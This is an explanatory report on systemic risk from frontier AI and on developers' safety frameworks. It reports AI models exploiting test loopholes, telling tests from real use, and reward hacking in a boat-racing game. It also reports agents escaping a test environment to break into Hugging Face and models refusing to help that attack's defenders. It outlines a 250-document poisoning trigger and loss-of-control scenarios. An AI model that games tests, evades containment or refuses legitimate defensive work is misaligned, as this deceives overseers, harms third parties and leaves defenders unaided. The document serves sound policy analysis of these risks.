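# Systemic risk from frontier AI and the gaps in how developers manage it

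## What systemic risk means and how developers came to publish safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated jobs, such as drafting a contract, finding the bug in a program and explaining how a virus gets into a cell. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. A company that trains such models is called a developer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

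Frontier models could harm people who never bought or used them. For now, developers largely decide for themselves how much of that risk is acceptable. Many explain how they decide in a safety framework, a published policy on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in the EU and California have since written rules around them.

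### Systemic risk in finance and in AI

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure spreads to the rest through the links between them. A bank that fails stops repaying the banks that lent to it. It also sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of the assets others hold, and depositors at healthy banks start to worry about whether their own money is safe. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, an American money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors then pulled their money out of other funds.

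The drafters of the EU's AI Act borrowed the term "systemic risk" but defined it differently. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and on to their customers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this definition unchanged.

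Some of the financial meaning survives in that last condition. If thousands of products run on one model, a flaw in the model can affect all of them. But the definition also covers harms that involve no chain of failures. If a small group used a model to make a dangerous pathogen, society could suffer even if no company failed and every product worked as designed. The risk spreads through access, because whatever one user can do with the model, other users with the same access can do too. For AI, then, systemic risk is the risk of harm to society at large, beyond the developer, its customers and any single accident.

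In July 2026, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to take actions by itself) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. One break-in at one company is an accident by any ordinary standard, and it bears on systemic risk only if agents running on similar models could do the same thing in many other places. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) therefore seems half right to present the incident as a real-world example of the kind of systemic risk the EU's AI Act is for.

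### The computing-power test

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as newer models improve. Taken literally, the definition could let a model drop out of the category within a couple of years without becoming any less dangerous.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model has such capabilities, so the law starts from the amount of computation used to train it, which is easier to measure. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. This threshold is a hundred times the European Commission's guideline for counting as a general-purpose model at all, which is 10^23 operations according to its *General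 FAQ*. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) on a large dataset.

Much of the appeal of the 10^25 threshold is that a developer can usually work out its computing budget before it has a finished model to test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make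 the first argument, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a given model is.

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of ability. One reason to raise the threshold is that, as developers spend more on training, a fixed one covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it.

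So far the debate has mostly been about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, could have been used to revise the threshold, but the Commission had preferred to keep the two matters separate because it can change the threshold itself through a delegated act. No such act has been found, so the threshold appears to remain at 10^25 as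 of December 2026.

### From the White House to Seoul

The safety frameworks have a separate and slightly older history. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, according to the news report *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024). They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. The commitments did not set a point at which a model would be too dangerous to release, so a company could publish alarming test results and still release the model without breaking its promises.

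The White House list had no if-then rule. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed a policy built on one in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Under such a policy, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, and says in advance what safeguards it will need once a model reaches that level. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers or tighter protection of its weights. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

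That same month, the British and South Korean governments got many more developers to promise what a few were already doing. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven of the White House companies, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

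### What the Seoul signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, of which the first four are the most important. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to give specific examples. They also agreed to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below those thresholds, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, they would "not [...] develop or deploy a model or system at all".

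For example, a developer decides that a model able to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen would be intolerable without safeguards. It tests its newest model and finds that the model can do this. It adds filters that block such answers, tightens security around the weights, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the developer may release the model. If it is above, the developer must improve the safeguards before release, or abandon the model if nothing works.

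In this example, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The text calls for input on thresholds from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and says companies should also take outsiders' test results into account as appropriate. But companies can define their thresholds by model abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use, or other factors, so two signatories can make the same promise with thresholds that can't be compared.

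The remaining paragraphs cover investment in better methods, internal responsibilities and transparency. Signatories may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share more with trusted actors. They may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. The text contains no penalty for breaking these commitments, and people disagree about whether signatories kept them or the earlier White House ones. Some supporters said at the time that the pledge would not be enough alone. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed it in the British government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" need to accompany it.

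### The twelve frameworks

Signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. The table gives part of that comparison, showing whether each framework names capability thresholds and whether it includes a pause commitment, which is a condition for halting the release or development of a model.

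| Developer | Framework | Capability thresholds | Halting release | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | yes | yes | yes |
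| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | yes | yes | no |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | no | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | no | no | no |

A "yes" means only that METR found such a passage in the version it read. Some passages are much firmer than others, and developers revise these documents. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Unlike the others, Cohere's and NVIDIA's documents devote much of their space to more everyday harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

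In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Meaningful" is judged against what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then be in place during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework is fairly specific about the abilities that trigger safeguards but much less specific about how much protection is sufficient.

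### Where people disagree

The most favourable view is that frameworks are the best tool available while the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, comes close to this view, calling them "an essential tool" in its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Critics accept that frameworks are better than nothing but ask why AI should be held to an easier standard than aviation or nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from such industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

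Another complaint is that the frameworks are too narrow. In the same study, most of the twelve scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has listed yet, and a framework gives little protection against a harm its authors never considered.

Others doubt that the wording matters much while developers are racing each other, though they can still think frameworks are worth having. They argue that a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals who carry on, without making society safer. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a waiver from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety.

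The last view, that the danger is overstated, is harder to combine with any of the others. President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax" (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). If this view is right, even a well-made framework mostly slows useful products.

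## Why frontier AI is argued to endanger society as a whole, and who disagrees

People who think frontier AI endangers society as a whole fear different outcomes. Some worry about terrorists using chatbots, others about a flaw that hits every bank in the same week or AI systems that nobody can switch off. A few expect a long decline rather than a single disaster. Each fear needs its own evidence, and some have much more than others.

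### Misuse by many people

The simplest argument is that developers sell access to their models to almost everyone, including the few people who want to do serious harm. If one user in a million wants to do so, a model with a hundred million users has a hundred such people among them, and safeguards have to stop every attempt they make.

Parts of this argument are documented. In their November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues noted that attackers given ten tries could get past a model's defences about half the time, although developers' figures had been improving slowly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by less than a year. Once someone downloads a model, the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. Some developers try to make such a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but researchers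 have undone this by retraining models on fewer than a hundred examples. People have already altered open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, and these are now the most common AI tools for making it.

The step from there to mass casualties is an inference. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. That was a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help. An attacker with perfect instructions would still need materials, equipment and some laboratory skill.

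### Many institutions, one model

Correlated failure is the route to societal harm that most resembles systemic risk in finance. Computer scientists call reliance on the same few models a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of computer worms in the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor take this argument seriously, though they are sceptical of most other arguments for catastrophe.

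According to Bengio and colleagues, as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. Every product built on that model could inherit the trigger.

Reliance on a shared model can do harm even when the model works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two companies that hire in turn from the same pool, each taking the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Each company can rank candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is available to both and more accurate than either. If both use the algorithm, they share its mistakes, so a good candidate it underrates gets no independent second assessment. The paper proves that the two companies together can end up with worse hires than if both had used their own judgement,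 even though the algorithm is the better choice for each. The proof concerns a very simple market, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

A scenario in which one frontier model causes hospitals and banks to fail in the same week is still a projection. Its likelihood depends on how many different models institutions use and how much they let a model do before a person checks its work.

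### Loss of control

The argument here has more steps, and each needs to hold.

1. Training rewards a model for behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what the developer wanted.
2. The developer's tests miss the difference.
3. People give the resulting system access to computers, money or other tools.
4. The system pursues the wrong aim in ways that people cannot readily stop.

Researchers have seen the first step many times. In one well-known case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. There is also evidence for the second step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish between a test and real use more often than they did a year earlier, and more often exploit loopholes in tests. OpenAI agents went further in July 2026,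 when they got out of a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). But Hugging Face contained the attack, and the fourth step remains an inference.

Many people who expect that step to come suddenly have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. By "leading" it meant that Claude could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) includes responses from two academics. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thought research was coming close to full automation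 and called it probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun of Cornell pointed out that developers have used older models to write code for newer ones for years.

Both can be right, because the share of the work AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up progress. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, progress may barely quicken. In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that developers do not report systematically on how much of their progress comes from AI, so outsiders can only guess how much AI is speeding it up.

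### Slow accumulation of harm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock that it once would have.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that AI could endanger society without any attacker, accident or shock. Governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies look after workers and customers for similar reasons. If AI systems come to do most of the work, those institutions can thrive while people do badly, and people lose much of their leverage to object. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not.

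The observed effects are still small and fall far short of disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but did find signs of weaker demand for people starting out in some occupations, such as writing. They also found early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. The disempowerment argument is also hard to test, because it predicts years of mild effects, and so does the view that nothing much is wrong.

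### Why a developer may accept too much risk

The usual economic explanation for why a sensible company would run risks like these with its own models is that it bears only part of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it an externality, and pollution is the standard example. A developer that releases a model sooner collects the extra revenue, but if the model contributes to a disaster, most of the harm falls on everyone else, and the developer cannot lose more than everything it owns.

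A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns the developer $2 billion and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the early release is a bad bet for society. If the developer is worth $500 billion and the disaster would bankrupt it, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it comes out $1.5 billion ahead on average.

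In symbols, let *s* be the developer's speed, *B(s)* its gain, *p(s)* the chance of disaster, *H* the harm, and *a* the share of the harm that the developer bears. The developer speeds up until *B′(s) = a · p′(s) · H*, where going slightly faster would add as much to its own expected loss as to its gain. Counting everyone's losses, it should stop where *B′(s) = p′(s) · H*. Because *a* is less than 1, the developer goes too fast, provided that each increase in speed adds less gain and at least as much risk as the one before.

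This argument is incomplete, though, because *B* includes only the developer's gain, and other people gain from AI too. If the early release in the example also brought users $12 billion in better medicine and cheaper software, it would be worth the risk. So a developer takes more risk than is best for society only if the harm it leaves out is larger than the benefits it leaves out. That seems likely where the harm is catastrophic and a few months' delay would lose little, but it is much less clear for ordinary mistakes.

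Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies compete at the expense of safety when they can push the costs onto others. Meatpackers, steamboat owners and clothing factories all did so, and mostly stopped when regulation made them pay. The market sometimes rewards safety too. Waymo, the most careful of the big self-driving companies, has pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence after a worse safety record and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But a crash is far easier to trace to a car than a social harm is to a social media feed, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that market pressure did little to make social media companies careful. Harm that accumulates slowly looks much more like the social media case. A catastrophe might be easier to trace, but a court could not collect $10 trillion in damages from a company worth $500 billion.

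### Ten developers at one per cent

The risks that separate developers accept also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, in one year and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over ten years.

Real developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so a mistake at one is probably a mistake at several. This makes at least one catastrophe less likely than if the developers were independent, because failures cluster in the same years. The average is still one failure per decade across the ten developers.

 

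If the ten developers could only fail together, from a shared cause, the yearly chance of any failure falls to 1%, but every failure involves all ten. That is better if one catastrophe would be as bad as ten, but worse if society could have survived a single developer's failure with help from those whose models still worked.

The table shows how much the answer moves with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the ten developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | In ten years |
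|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1% each, half of it from a cause that strikes all ten | 5.4% | 42% |
| 1% each, all of it from such a cause | 1% | 9.6% |
| Racing raises each developer's independent risk to 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% each or zero for all, with zero nine times as likely | 6.5% | 10% |

In the last row, each developer's risk still averages 1%, but the doubt is about whether the danger exists at all. If it does, a catastrophe within ten years is almost certain, and if it doesn't, none will occur however long the developers continue. The ten-year risk therefore stops at about 10%, and one year without a catastrophe would cut the chance that the danger is real from 10% to under 4%. The 63% figure depends on treating the 1% as a known risk that recurs independently each year, like the risk of a car crash. Even so, 10% is a large risk for ten companies to take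 on everyone's behalf.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a consensus on the evidence. More than a hundred experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over thirty countries and international bodies. Contributors came from both sides of the argument. Kapoor helped write it and Narayanan advised on it, while Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were also in the writing group. The report makes no policy recommendations. It uses "systemic risks" in its own sense, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, and covers weapons and loss of control under other headings.

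Bengio and colleagues treat some harms as established. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, though nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states use it in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues also say fairly firmly that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

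According to the report, economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Some expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. The report also leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders people trying to make biological weapons. It considers a slowdown, continued progress at the current pace, and a dramatic acceleration all plausible through 2030.

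The report concluded that the systems it assessed lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. This judgement is now more out of date than the others. The report drew on evidence from before December 2025, when the best agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Agents now work alone for far longer, and the Hugging Face break-in came five months after publication. None of that amounts to a system beyond anyone's control, but the systems now in use are not the ones the report assessed.

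Some of the disagreement is about method as well as facts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to how fast the technology changes. Developers have usually moved on to the next generation of models by the time researchers have agreed on how to study the previous one.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be about as important as electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will remake the world at its own pace unless somebody stops it.

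Part of their case is that new technology takes time to change society. After a method is invented, someone has to build a useful product with it, and then people have to change how they work, which takes longest. Electric generators had been around for nearly forty years before they made much difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for detecting sepsis made by Epic, a medical software company. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

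Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. They expect safeguards inside the model to be either too strict or too easy to get round, because whether an output is harmful can depend on what the user does with it. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. Defenders can use AI too. Google has used language models to find bugs in open-source software before attackers do.

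They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk (last row of the table). By this they mean that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but research might tell us. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, to which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. They also expect organisations to try out an AI system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail long before it had any power. They would not reason from the 1% in the illustration, because nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer can for car crashes, or calculate it, as a poker player can for a hand of cards.

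"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, meaning a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. It says early warning systems, whistleblower protections and funding for defenders would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The paper opposes nonproliferation, its term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models. It argues that such limits would be very hard to enforce and would recreate the monoculture problem by making more of society depend on fewer models.

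### The replies, and the events of 2026

Slow adoption is a good answer to predictions of sudden mass unemployment but a much weaker answer to fears of misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who discusses the question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic half of the case that AI is normal and rejects the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) set out his position and reply to it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this justifies government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their view of misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. They think the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each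 new ability.

They also estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, restrictions give governments very little time, which they should use to strengthen defences. This seems right, and the argument that society needs resilience is strong, but they argue less convincingly that society will have it in time. A few months is not long to repair the software of every hospital, or to get every company that sells DNA to screen its orders, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

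By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI. He says that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it and how willing the developer is to hold it back. Amodei has an obvious interest in the idea that careful developers make AI safe, since Anthropic markets itself as one. Still, his position is more compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's than it sounds. A filter that stops most casual attackers is worth having even if determined ones get through, and they say much the same about training models to refuse.

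The normal-technology view is harder to defend when it claims that risk comes mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, because some risks can arise before hospitals or factories adopt a system. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* argues that the incident undermines the assumption that a person will be able to notice and step in. Sarma and colleagues add that AI research agents inside a company already have an insider's access to its code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one could quietly affect later models.

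The same incident also supports the case for resilience. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to help. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that defenders need wide access to strong models within hours, Geo News reports. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a very similar argument about safeguards that lack context.

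Those who fear the worst also cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release in 2026. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says the larger danger is that Anthropic will use such models to build their successors. The discovery is better evidence about hacking than about runaway self-improvement, and the same ability can help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them.

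Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have spent much of the year checking large claims about AI. In May, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

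The two sides have moved closer together on self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that they now expect abilities to keep improving quickly and are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. So far they think agents cannot, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. That result comes from two case studies, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. Developers could supply much better evidence, since they know how much of their own research AI does and whether it is speeding them up. Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to publish figures like its 26%.

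## The case for developers' own safety frameworks

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires evidence about that model, and the company that trained it holds most of that evidence. By the time most outsiders first see a frontier model, on its release day, its developer has spent weeks or months testing it and knows things about it that the public may never learn. This is one of the main reasons for letting developers manage severe risks under their own frameworks, though its strength depends on what a framework actually makes a company do.

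### From a list of dangers to a release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because someone might use the model to help make a chemical or biological weapon. The release went through every step of a typical safety framework.

A developer begins by choosing which dangers to watch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria. Frontier AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. Biological weapons meet all five criteria, and Anthropic's list also includes them.

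Next, the developer writes a threat scenario, which describes who might do the harm and how. For ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) focused mainly on attackers with modest resources and expertise. The choice of attacker determines how strong the safeguards must be, since a filter that stops a lone chemistry graduate may barely slow down an intelligence service.

The developer works out the capability threshold from the scenario, as the least a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to happen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as worded in April 2026, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and each level is a list of safeguards, so a model whose capabilities outgrew the ASL-2 safeguards needed the ASL-3 ones. Anthropic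 promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Developers then test the model to find out the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

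At this step, Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but they did not show that it had. Anthropic treated the model as if it had reached the threshold and applied ASL-3, because it could no longer show that the model was safe enough without it. Anthropic has since described the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models can pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests alone cannot show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

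The safeguards were of two kinds. Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, scan both the user's request and the model's answer and block material that could help with a weapon. Trusted users can get exemptions, because a vaccine researcher may need to ask some of the same questions as a terrorist. Anthropic also tests the filters by attacking them, pays outsiders who find ways past them, and watches for new methods.

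The other kind of safeguard protects the model weights. Filters are of little use if the weights are easy to steal, because a thief could run the model without them. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software and its updates. These precautions fall far short of what would stop a major state. In a report that Anthropic cites, the RAND Corporation judged security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

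After that the developer has to judge the residual risk. For misuse, it is roughly

*R = N × q × u × H*

where *N* is the number of people who try, *q* is the chance that any one of them gets past the safeguards, *u* is how much the model's help raises their chance of carrying out an attack, and *H* is the harm if they do. An attacker can usually try again, so *q* has to cover all of a person's attempts. A developer can estimate *q* by paying people to attack the filters. Laboratory trials are a way of getting at *u*. For *N* and *H* it is mostly guessing. So a developer might have good evidence that its filters cut *q* from 50% to 5%, and the risk tenfold, without knowing whether the remaining tenth is large or small.

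This may be why frameworks describe the goal with words such as "acceptable" rather than a number. Anthropic explained its reasoning in a Safeguards Report that May and released the model with ASL-3 protections in place.

The last step, review, continues for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It says it has kept improving the safeguards at a reasonable cost. Nobody has settled whether the first models under ASL-3 needed it, or how well it would hold against a patient attacker. Anthropic declines to guarantee results against people who keep adapting.

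### Who has the last word

The frameworks of the three best-known developers follow much the same steps, but they give the final decision to different people. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI has said it will revise its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
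|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives advice | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Internal and, where needed, external experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who is above them | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve in some cases | Safety and Security Committee of the board, which oversees decisions | Unnamed; there are "escalation procedures" |
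| Who handles changes to the rules | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Advisory group can recommend changes | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |

OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, whether the advisers want more caution or less. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy is one of the two people who decide whether to go ahead. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission, usually hear about the decision afterwards. But both must approve it beforehand if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

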